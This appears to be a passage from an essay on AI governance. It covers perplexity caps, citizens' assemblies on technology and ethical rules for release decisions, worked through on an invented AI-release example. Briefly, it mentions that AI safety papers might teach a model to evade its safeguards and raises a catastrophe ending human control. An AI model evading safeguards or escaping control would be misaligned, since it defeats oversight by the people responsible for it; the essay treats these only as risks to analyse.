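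They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the pieces of text that actually come next, its loss is L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ, and its perplexity is e^L. For example, if three correct pieces had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and its cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces.

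Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's figures the week before, although they gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a researcher at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who would rather base limits on perplexity than on computing power. A perplexity limit would account for efficiency gains.

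Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he welcomes shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss covers only the first stage of training. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A limit on loss would not restrict that stage, so laboratories could keep improving their models there.

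Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of abilities rose 52 per cent as fast as the best downloadable models' scores (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If closed models behave similarly, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov is unsure that the result transfers. The cap would slow companies less if it led them to move money into reinforcement learning.

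The proposal also lacks an institution. Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. A FINRA-style body could fill some of these gaps, but only if a statute backed it. Without a statute, rivals who agreed to hold back their products might also violate American competition law. Pachocki's version may reduce that risk, because each laboratory would adopt the common limits individually.

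OpenAI leaves the largest question, how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, to society. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), the company had already called for people around the world to decide the bounds democratically. It admitted then that it did not know how to design the mechanism, and it still has not proposed one.

An AI company may not need to wait for every rival to agree before it adopts a rule. McKee examined fifty older mechanisms of control and found that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. The sample may favour rules that survived, since people tend to forget rules that a lone adopter soon abandoned, as Anthropic abandoned its pause. Even so, OpenAI could have published a first limit for its own models and named the person who would enforce it.

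## Citizens' assemblies and public panels on technology

A citizens' assembly is one way for the public to set the limits that OpenAI has left to society. Organisers choose ordinary people, largely by lot, give them time and evidence, and ask for their recommendations. Few public bodies are further from Weber's model of an office, because the members have no training in the subject, no career to protect and no superior.

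Sortition, or choosing people by lot, is much older than modern bureaucracy. Ancient Athens drew the 500 members of its council by lot every year, and many courts still find jurors this way. Unlike juries, whose verdicts decide cases, nearly all modern citizens' assemblies only advise.

### How an assembly works

EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI over two weekends in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes each step.

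The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who completed the questionnaire, 177 were willing and free to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 of them by a weighted lottery, which gave under-represented groups a better chance. About 49 per cent of the volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 37.5 per cent of the final group. Weighting can correct for education, age or politics but not for interest in the subject, and only about one in forty of the people who got a letter volunteered.

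On the first day, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center explained how AI works, and two members of the Swiss parliament discussed regulation. On the second day, the participants questioned experts and identified eight groups of issues, which they cut to five on the third day. On the fourth day, they drafted proposals in small groups, debated and voted on them together, and edited the wording on a large screen. They produced 20 proposals, including a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

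The last step is an official response, in which a government explains what it will accept and why. No government had commissioned the Swiss assembly, so none had a duty to respond.

### Denmark's consensus conferences

The Danish parliament took this kind of advice earlier and more seriously than most. In 1986 it set up a Board of Technology to assess new technologies and encourage public debate about them. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks, 2005) traces the Board's best-known method to the United States, where panels of experts had assessed medical technologies at "consensus development conferences" since 1977. The Danish version used panels of lay people instead.

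According to *Consensus Conferences*, the Board held a conference several months before parliament had to deal with an issue, so politicians could hear from the panel before committing themselves. *The Danish Consensus Conference* gives the usual panel size as 12 to 16 people. They spent two weekends learning the basics, writing their questions and helping to choose the experts. At the public conference they heard and cross-examined the experts, then withdrew to write a report, often late into the night. They had to look for wording that everyone could accept instead of taking a vote. The experts could then correct factual errors in the report but could not change its conclusions.

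One of these conferences, on genetically modified food, ran from 12 to 15 March 1999. European shops had been selling food with modified soya for about two years, and shoppers often could not tell which products contained it. Participedia, an online collection of cases of public participation, records that 14 citizens gave their opinions on the ethics of such food and how to regulate it. Canada and Australia held conferences on the same subject that month, and all three panels wanted labelling. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, because the conclusions of a panel of about 14 people could easily depend on who was on it.

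In June 1999 the Danish government joined four other governments in blocking new approvals of genetically modified crops until the European Union had rules on labelling and traceability. This matched what the panel wanted, but the other four reached the same position without a Danish panel, and many European voters already distrusted the crops.

The link is clearer after the first conference, held in 1987 on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament then decided not to fund work on animals in a gene technology research programme. Two years later, after a conference on irradiated food, it rejected irradiation for everything except dried spices. Parliament might have made both decisions anyway, but each was specific and came shortly after a panel had addressed the same question.

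The Board lost its state funding in the 2012 budget. The research ministry's draft bill, *Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser, 2011), repealed the Board's founding Act in a single sentence. EPTA (2011), a network of European technology assessment offices, told parliament that it was "very surprised" and praised the Board's leading role. In June 2012 a non-profit foundation took over the Board's name and work. The foundation expected annual turnover of about 9 million kroner (€1.2 million), according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, and needed rules to keep its projects independent of the clients who paid for them.

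Britain's embryo authority survived a similar threat at about the same time because clinics and laboratories wanted to keep it. The Danish panels issued no licences, so no industry needed them, and their members had dispersed. Much of the panels' appeal was their independence from organised interests, but this also left them with few defenders.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

AI companies have tried asking lay panels how a chatbot should behave. Anthropic trains its models partly on written principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to find out which principles the public would choose. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

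The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used a website called Polis to propose rules and vote on one another's, contributing 1,127 proposed rules and casting 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and rules they thought training could not implement, which left 275 rules.

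A simple majority would have let a large group outvote a small one every time. The researchers therefore sorted participants into groups by their voting patterns, found two, and scored each statement *s* by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

GAC stands for "group-aware consensus". The larger group had 708 people and the smaller 386. If everyone in the larger group and 40 per cent of the smaller one agreed with a statement, 79 per cent of all participants would support it. But its GAC score would be only 0.4 (1 × 0.4), well below the effective cut-off of 0.723. The researchers had set the cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

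*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. The score only partly addresses this problem, because it protects only the minorities that the software finds. Suppose 10 per cent of participants, spread evenly across both groups, object to a rule that would harm them. The rule still scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and is included.

The public's constitution and Anthropic's shared about half their concepts. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's mostly prohibited bad behaviour.

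The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well on tests of language (72.3 and 72.4 per cent) and mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent), and human raters saw little difference between them. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model gave answers to political survey questions that were slightly less like Americans' opinions, by two or three percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this was because it declined to give an opinion more often, as its rules on impartiality encouraged.

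The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. They also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, which are the cases people most need to decide. Participants voted without discussing anything, so the process was closer to an unusually well-designed survey than to a Danish consensus conference.

The experiment had one modest effect on a product when, in March 2024, Anthropic added a principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. But as the political theorist Hélène Landemore points out, a small internal team wrote the new constitution of January 2026, with advice from a few outside experts and the model itself. OpenAI's 2023 programme of public input paid ten teams to build prototypes. Landemore, who advised the programme, says in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*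 that it never grew to near the scale the company could support.

### What became of the recommendations

Later panels involved more discussion, though it is hard to show that any of them changed a decision. In November 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab worked with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash to bring together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents. The lab's *People Shaping AI* explains that participants read vetted briefing material, questioned experts and talked in small online groups. They were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They were less wary if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it.

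Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) presents this as useful evidence of what people expect and makes no commitment to act on it. Companies also had commercial reasons to add an approval button, so a product that matched those expectations would be weak evidence that the forum had influenced it.

The previous month, the same laboratory had run a deliberation on Colorado's law about automated decisions in areas such as housing and health care. It compared 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado with 340 people in control groups, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The control groups help separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of the news, but they cannot show whether legislators listened.

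An Irish panel has the best claim to have influenced a government. The patient organisation IPPOSI ran a citizens' jury on AI in health care over twelve weeks in late 2024. Saintraint (2025), in *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare*, reports that 24 jurors, drawn from 371 applicants, rated each proposal on a scale from "love it" to "loathe it". A proposal passed if at least 80 per cent of jurors could live with it. The jurors' 25 recommendations included a national strategy by 2026 and a statutory regulator for AI in health care.

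In March 2026, the health minister launched the national strategy the jury had asked for, on time. Ward (2026), in *Strategy meets reality*, says it is "grounded in" the jury's recommendations, but Ward, a partner at the consultancy EY, does not say which ones. Government of Ireland's *Minister for Health publishes Ireland's first national AI for Care Strategy* instead credits the coalition's programme for government. It also relies on guidance from an existing health authority and does not mention the new regulator. The jury may have had some influence on the strategy's contents.

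Irish politicians have since asked for a larger body, a national citizens' assembly on AI. A parliamentary committee recommended one in December 2025, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The committee's vice-chair was still asking for it six months later, in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

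### Fairness and the power to bind

Supporters argue first that a lottery is fair, because everyone in the pool has some chance of a seat and no one can win one with money or fame. *AI governance*, by DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies, adds that rotation shares out both the work and the privilege of deciding. In practice the pool leaves out most people who are busy or uninterested, but so does politics, and few legislatures resemble their country's population as closely as the Swiss panel did.

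Members drawn by lot are also hard for an industry to capture. They do not need campaign money, and most will never apply for a job at an AI company. An expert AI regulator would have trouble matching this because it has to recruit from the industry.

A third argument is that a panel that must persuade nearly all its members has to look for reasons that people with different beliefs can accept, as the Warnock committee did over embryos. The Danish and Irish rules encouraged this, but voting alone on a website does not. Requiring consensus also has a drawback, because a panel can reach it by choosing vague words.

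These panels cannot bind anyone to their recommendations. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised the 150 members of France's climate convention that their proposals would go forward "without filter". He rejected three outright, and his government weakened many others. Ireland handled this better in 2018, when voters legalised abortion by about two to one after an assembly of 99 citizens had recommended it. The referendum gave the assembly's detailed proposal the authority it lacked. A referendum would be too slow to decide on a model due for release next week, but it could settle a lasting limit like the 14-day rule.

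Parliament could also give a panel binding powers directly, as it did with the lay majority of Britain's embryo authority. But those members answer to ministers, whom voters can remove, whereas nobody can vote out a randomly chosen panel. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers pay too much attention to temporary panels and should instead study how enduring democratic publics shape collective behaviour. The complaint is fair because, unlike an assembly that has dissolved, a trade union that loses an argument over AI can come back with its members the next year.

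### Who writes the question?

A company can get a convenient answer by influencing the question, without having to influence the participants. The Stanford forum asked how people should use AI agents and where they saw the most value in them. Both questions presuppose that companies will sell the agents. Participants could ask for safeguards, but nobody asked them whether companies should delay selling the agents.

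The Swiss assembly had a less obvious version of this problem. An AI research centre organised it, helped to fund it and supplied its main expert. Among other things, the assembly proposed lasting public funding for AI research, and listed EPFL first among its examples. Participants also left with a more favourable view of AI, on average. Better information could explain this, but so could spending four days as guests of AI researchers. Participants rated the organisers as highly neutral, and 57 per cent of the people who answered the earlier survey already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, so the funding proposal may well have been the participants' own idea.

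Organisers can reduce their influence. The Irish jury had an independent oversight panel, and outside groups checked Stanford's briefing material. The Danes went further by letting panel members write the questions and, according to Open University course material on such conferences, choose the experts. But panel members can't ask about issues they don't know exist. At a 1995 conference on gene therapy, experts told the Danish panel that patents could not cover medical treatments. European patent law did exclude methods of treatment, but it allowed patents on the products doctors use in them, which a patent lawyer would have asked about.

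### Cost, speed and secrets

Cost is a minor problem. A Danish medical conference on the American model cost about $50,000 in 1989, excluding fees, according to the National Academies. Even the French climate convention, at more than €5 million, was cheap compared with the decisions it discussed.

Slowness is a bigger problem. The Irish jury took twelve weeks, and by the time a national assembly had reported, developers would have replaced the models it discussed. DemocracyNext thinks a little delay may be useful because it gives people time to reach decisions that others will accept. This argument holds for setting lasting rules, but not for responding to an attack in progress.

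Landemore proposes three stages that move at different speeds. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft within months. Online groups would then improve it, and national assemblies and a global one would revise or replace it if time allowed. She admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy and that chatbots tend to flatten the differences between people's values. The companies she wants to restrain would also own the only record of what people had said, at least until the slower stages produced their own.

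*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes dividing the work instead. Specialists would investigate incidents and officials would handle emergencies, within limits that an assembly had set in advance. An assembly would later judge whether they had respected those limits. This arrangement would allow a quick response, but it handles secrecy less well. The essay gives secret information as one reason to keep assemblies away from technical investigations, yet an assembly may need the same information for its later review.

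Lay people can sometimes handle secret evidence. British courts have used juries to try spies and terrorists in closed court, after security checks on the jurors. A citizens' panel could work the same way, but the intelligence agencies would then help decide who sat on it. If the panel instead saw only a public summary, it would depend on whoever wrote that summary.

Secrecy also affects the most ambitious proposal, a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity and be independent of both laboratories and states. Landemore (2026) makes this proposal with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. The paper compares the AI race to a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Each hunter would prefer a share of the stag, and goes after the hare only if he expects the others to leave. Companies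 and governments might likewise slow down if each could see that its rivals had done so. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators whom the laboratories engage, using thresholds the laboratories define, cannot reassure a rival government.

People might trust such an assembly more than a company's auditor, but it could report only on what inspectors showed it. An independent assembly would also be hard to set up in China, where organisers would need the government's permission to choose members by lottery.

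### When an assembly becomes permanent

Most of these weaknesses arise because each assembly starts from scratch. A permanent assembly could choose its own subjects, keep track of its recommendations and press for a reply. But it would also need staff and written procedures, and might gradually become the kind of office it was meant to replace.

Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of eastern Belgium, has had a citizens' council since 2019. Its 24 members choose subjects for assemblies of 25 to 50 residents drawn by lot. Council members are themselves drawn by lot from past assemblies and serve for 18 months. The regional parliament must discuss each set of recommendations with the citizens in public and give reasons if it rejects any. A permanent secretary on the parliament's staff organises the work.

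The secretary's job fits Weber's description well, with a salary, a superior, files and fixed duties, but the members' role does not, because they have no career there and soon leave. This division worsens the imbalance Weber saw between officials and their political masters, because a citizen on the council for 18 months is more of an amateur than a politician with 20 years in parliament. The secretary will know which experts are good, what the last assembly tried and how ministers reacted. Members can probably keep control in a region of about 80,000 people with a tiny secretariat, but this would be harder in a national AI assembly with a hundred staff and classified files.

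It also matters which institution houses an assembly's secretariat. Brussels has a recurring climate assembly, whose fourth round, in autumn 2026, asked some 65 residents how the region could make digital technology sustainable and fair. The regional government and its environment agency organise the assembly, according to Hannaert's *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (2026). An agency that already has a climate policy therefore helps run the body that advises on it. Experts advise the participants and help analyse their proposals.

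| | Danish consensus conferences | Collective Constitutional AI | Ostbelgien's citizens' council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | The Act behind the Board of Technology | A company's decision | A decree of the regional parliament |
| Staff | 12 to 16 lay people, helped by the Board's employees | 1,002 people online, with researchers as moderators | 24 citizens and a permanent secretary |
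| Who pays | The state, until the 2012 budget | The organisers | The regional parliament |
| Decision rule | Consensus | Agreement across opinion groups | Choose subjects, then look for broad agreement |
| Who can overrule it | Parliament, without giving reasons | The company | The regional parliament, with public reasons |
| Form | Copied | Layered | Layered |

Assemblies are also becoming more alike. The Danes copied an American conference, and the Swiss and Irish panels of 2024 and 2025 followed much the same stages as the Danish ones. Specialist organisations such as Demoscan in Switzerland and the Stanford laboratory now design assemblies and carry their methods from one client to the next. DiMaggio and Powell argued that professions make organisations more alike, and assembly design looks like a new profession. The Citizens' Track on AI, a 2026 campaign to bring citizen deliberation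 into the UN's AI talks, already has an interim secretariat.

Participants don't seem to mind bureaucracy. When free to make their own recommendations, the Swiss assembly asked for a federal AI office, an independent audit body and a task force on cybercrime, and the Irish jury asked for a statutory regulator.

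## Which ethical rule should decide

Officials, engineers and citizens chosen by lot would all need a rule for deciding when to refuse a technology. The rival rules are easiest to compare on one invented case. Releasing a new AI model yields 10 units of benefit a month until a successor replaces it two years from now. With probability *p*, the model has a hidden danger that will cause a loss of 2,000 units. A three-month test delays the release, which loses 30 units of benefit, but lets developers fix 80 per cent of such dangers. Experts' estimates of *p* range from 0.1 per cent to 5 per cent. The body in charge can allow the release now, require the test first, or forbid the model.

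### Adding up costs and benefits

Under a cost-benefit rule, officials multiply each possible gain and loss by its probability, add them up, and choose the option with the highest total. The test prevents an expected loss of 0.8 × *p* × 2,000, or 1,600*p*, and costs 30, so it is worth running if *p* is above 30/1,600, or about 1.9 per cent. Its expected net result ranges from a loss of about 28 units at the lowest estimate of *p* to a gain of 50 at the highest. Forbidding the model is worse than testing it at every estimate in the range.

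The US Congress wrote the cost-benefit rule into law in 1936, when it allowed federal flood-control works if the benefits "to whomsoever they may accrue" exceeded the costs. The rule has the advantage of counting losses that are easy to overlook, such as three months without a useful AI model, as well as the harm from an accident.

But officials need a value for *p* to do the sum, and the experts disagree by a factor of fifty. If officials take the ordinary average of the two extremes, they get 2.55 per cent and order the test. When estimates differ this widely, some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which here is the square root of the two extremes multiplied together. That gives about 0.7 per cent, and the model goes on sale untested. The decision depends on which average officials use, and few members of the public would ever hear about that choice.

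### When the worst case decides

Supporters of precaution think officials should act before such disputes are settled. The best-known version of this view is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. Under that principle, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific ..." is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The developer could not argue that the test must wait until the experts agree, but officials would still have to show that the test was worth its cost.

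Other versions of the precautionary principle are much stricter. Scientists, lawyers and environmentalists meeting at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 wanted whoever proposes an activity to bear the burden of proof. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* discusses a version that lacks Rio's cost-effectiveness condition and so can require precautions that a cost-benefit analysis would reject.

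Philosophers have tried to turn precaution into an exact rule. The usual candidate is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The table gives the value of each option in the example, after deducting the lost three months.

| | The model is safe | It is dangerous, and the test leads to a fix | It is dangerous, and the test does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 240 | −1,760 | −1,760 |
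| Test, then release | 210 | 210 | −1,790 |
| Forbid | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Officials who followed maximin would forbid the model, however small *p* was. If they could not forbid it, they would have to release it untested, even though a test would make the disaster five times less likely, because the worst outcome after a test is the same disaster plus a wasted 30 units.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended maximin in 2006, but only under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists them:

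1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic enough to take seriously.

When experts differ by a factor of fifty, the first condition is probably met. The second is much harder to meet. People might not mind losing a slightly better chatbot, but they would mind losing a model that designs medicines, so Gardiner's rule may not apply to the models that matter most. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes his claim that the rule matches common intuitions about caution. It argues that practices in ship navigation match them better, and that it makes little sense to rank precautionary principles from weak to strong.

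A less extreme rule gives bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the rest. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak bases such rules on people's reluctance to take risks, which she thinks is a better foundation than their dislike of unknown probabilities. Officials using such a rule could count it in the test's favor that it makes the disaster less likely.

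Another alternative is minimax regret, which compares choices by how much worse each could turn out than the best choice available. If *p* is really 5 per cent, releasing now is 50 units worse than testing. If *p* is really 0.1 per cent, testing is about 28 units worse than releasing. Forbidding the model could be 238 units worse than the best choice. Testing has the smallest maximum regret, so officials would require it. Two economists, Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke, prefer this rule to maximin because it counts benefits that people give up. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson replies that precaution means avoiding the worst case, so maximin is the better interpretation of it.

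### The risks of delay

Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts weak versions of the principle, such as the Rio Declaration's, but argues that a strong version gives no guidance. If officials must prevent every serious possible harm, they can neither allow a new drug, because it might injure people, nor delay it, because patients might die waiting. A country that rejects nuclear power will probably burn more coal, which also kills people. Sunstein thinks strong precaution seems usable only because people overlook some of the risks. For example, they mind losses more than missed gains, and they tend to assume that nature is benign.

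This objection is decisive against the instruction "avoid all serious risks", but not against maximin, which compares options and always selects at least one. It does give us reason to doubt the zeros in the table's last row. If the model might have found a treatment for a deadly disease, forbidding its release also has a terrible worst case, and maximin might then allow it. Much of the argument about precaution is about which values belong in that row.

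Sunstein also explains why sensible people might pay for more safety than the cost-benefit rule recommends. Most people would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. They buy insurance for the same reason. A body that shared this attitude might require the test even when *p* was somewhat below 1.9 per cent, but the attitude would not justify paying an unlimited price for safety.

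### People who do not exist yet

Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born philosopher, thought an ethics designed for neighbours and contemporaries was inadequate for modern technology. The people most affected may not be born for centuries, so they cannot vote, sue or refuse. He therefore proposed a new version of Kant's moral law, which Transnational.live's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023) quotes as a duty to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". According to Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, he also held that nobody may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole.

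In the example, whether Jonas's prohibition applies depends on what the 2,000 stands for. If it is the cost of repairing hacked banks, the prohibition does not apply. If it includes a chance of human extinction, the prohibition forbids the model whether the estimate is 5 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and even after the test, because a fifth of the dangers would remain. Jonas also recommended a "heuristic of fear", which gives pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. Officials who followed it when facing an ordinary danger would lean towards the 5 per cent estimate and require the test.

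Critics reply that people who systematically discount good news end up with false beliefs. This problem is partly solved if scientists report the evidence evenly and only regulators err on the side of caution. A more serious problem arises when humanity might be at stake whichever way officials decide. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that a powerful AI system might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Jonas's duty not to gamble doesn't help officials if refusing the model is also a gamble.

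### Innocent until proven guilty

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology, would reverse the burden of proof. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) argues that people should generally be free to experiment with new technologies and business models. He predicts that requiring innovators to seek officials' approval first will lead to fewer and worse services, higher prices and slower growth. In a passage from his 2020 book, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), he treats innovators as "innocent until proven guilty". His rule allows an exception where people can agree on a compelling reason for one.

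The experts' estimates run from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Because they have not agreed on one, the developer releases the model and the courts deal with any harm afterwards. That works if the developer expects to pay for the harm. If it has only 200 units of assets and receives the whole monthly benefit, the test is worth running for the developer only when 0.8 × *p* × 200 exceeds 30, or when *p* is above 18.75 per cent. It would therefore skip the test even at the experts' highest estimate. A developer that could pay the full 2,000 would have the same threshold as society, which suggests that permissionless innovation suits harms small enough for somebody to compensate. Compulsory insurance could extend that range, though insurers would also need an estimate of *p*.

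Winter and Bullock add that no reasonable person wants to let private individuals buy nuclear weapons freely. Almost everyone therefore abandons the presumption of innocence at some level of danger. Thierer's exception allows for this, so he and his critics differ mainly on how much evidence officials need before they act, and on who suffers while they collect it.

### Too early or too late

Waiting for evidence has a drawback now called the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can change it easily but doesn't know which changes it needs. By the time the harm is obvious, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his cases, leaded petrol, refineries and engines had been designed around the additive by the time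 the evidence of harm was strong.

AI already offers examples of acting too early. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, later vetoed, that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* describes a reversal in safety research. Two or three years ago researchers wanted models to learn from papers on AI safety, to help them understand what people wanted. Now many want those papers left out because they may teach a model how to evade its safeguards. A law written back then might have required developers to include them.

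Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can correct cheaply. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had worked out part of the reasoning a few years earlier in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to develop a piece of wilderness. A government that builds a dam cannot restore the valley, but if it waits, it can still build next year and may by then know how valuable the valley is. Waiting therefore has a value that a simple comparison of today's costs and benefits misses, even for a government that does not mind risk. Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict development to some extent. The OECD now describes this "quasi-option value" as an addition to cost-benefit analysis. This value arises only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible step and a real prospect of learning more.

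The same reasoning can be used to estimate the value of the power to refuse. Suppose the three-month test also identifies the dangers that developers cannot fix, and officials may then keep the model off the market. Testing is then better than immediate release when *p* is above about 1.5 per cent, instead of 1.9. If *p* is 5 per cent, the power to refuse adds about 18 units to the value of the test. Maximin also no longer counts against testing, because the worst outcome is zero, the same as for forbidding the model, and the other outcomes are better. These figures assume a test that misses nothing, which no AI evaluator has. With a weaker test the power is worth less, but it still has value if officials would sometimes be right to use it. A testing body without a veto, such as CAISI, cannot provide this part of the benefit.

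### Whose options?

Winter and Bullock, two lawyers at a research institute on AI law, apply the idea to the state. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later. Their case rests on four premises:

- AI as important as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it.
- A technology with such military uses will need some government oversight.
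- Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

They recommend that companies report on their models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that governments test models, hire experts and help protect model weights from theft.

Arrow and Fisher, by contrast, put a value on delaying the irreversible act itself, which in the example could be the release of a downloadable model. Winter and Bullock want to keep the government's options open and let most releases go ahead. They would probably have the developer report its own safety tests and have the government pay for testers, but they would be unlikely to impose a three-month delay on every new model until the evidence of danger was clearer. Even a well-prepared government, however, has few options left once a developer has put dangerous weights on the internet.

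The plan also leaves open when officials should use their new capacity. Winter and Bullock partly answer this with "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated event occurs. In the example, the trigger might be a test result that raised most experts' estimates above 1.9 per cent. Somebody would still have to choose the trigger in advance, so part of the Collingridge dilemma remains.

They would spend an "almost unlimited amount" of money and effort on preparation, reasoning that a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify it. This resembles the argument for strict precaution, in which a small chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. They resist that argument because AI also has enormous possible benefits, so their own version works only if preparing the government has no comparable downside. They concede that officials might misuse new powers, so they leave emergency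 powers out of their proposals. In a July article, Bullock (2026) repeats that he cannot promise there will be no abuse. In the weeks before that article, the Commerce Department had used a law written for other purposes to take Anthropic's models off the market. That episode supports the case for preparation, because a government without good options may use a bad one, but it also supports the worry about abuse, because more options would give officials more to misuse.

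### Losses that nobody can undo

The answer changes if people can reverse the harm. Suppose the danger first shows up as minor incidents, and the developer withdraws the model after a loss of 100 instead of 2,000. The test is then worthwhile only if *p* is above 37.5 per cent, far above any expert's estimate, so officials should allow the release and watch closely. This reasoning applies to a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but not to one that thousands of people have already copied.

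So far a single rule covers both cases, provided that officials count the right loss and the value of learning. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) adds two separate principles. The first is that when an irreversible harm is of unknown size and likelihood, regulators should buy an "option" to prevent it later, as Arrow and Fisher would. The second is that when a catastrophe is possible, regulators should take special precautions against the worst case.

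"Irreversible" is an ambiguous word, however. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that any loss is irreversible in the sense that time does not run backwards. The word can also refer to a loss of flexibility, which keeping an option open prevents, or to the loss of something unique, such as a species. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, treats the premium for avoiding irreparable losses as a way to gain time to learn. Delay can also cause irreversible losses, as when a patient dies before a drug is approved, and a badly designed law may stay in force for decades.

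Officials who use a poor estimate of *p* for ordinary accidents can compare it with what happens and improve it. They could not do this after a catastrophe that destroyed society's ability to recover, such as one that killed everyone or permanently ended human control. Cost-benefit analysis with an allowance for learning therefore seems adequate for harms that people can repair, compensate for or at least survive, but credible threats of anything worse call for a fixed limit. American nuclear law already combines a fixed minimum with a cost-benefit test in this way. Deciding which threats fall under the fixed limit remains hard, because anyone who wants the stricter rule has a reason to describe a danger as irreversible.

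The table applies the rules to the original example. Except where noted, the 2,000 is assumed to be a large but survivable loss.

| Rule | If experts agree on 0.1% | If estimates run from 0.1% to 5% | If experts agree on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs and benefits | Release | Test or release, depending on the average | Test |
| Maximin, under Gardiner's conditions | Does not apply | Forbid, or test if officials can refuse afterwards | Does not apply |
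| Minimax regret | Release | Test | Test |
| Jonas's duty | Forbid if humanity is at stake | The same; otherwise test | Forbid if humanity is at stake |
| Permissionless innovation | Release | Release | Test, if 5% is a compelling reason |
| Radical optionality | Release, with reporting | Release, with reporting and more government testers | Probably test |
| Fair procedure | Any option, for public reasons and with an appeal | The same | The same |

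### What the arithmetic leaves out

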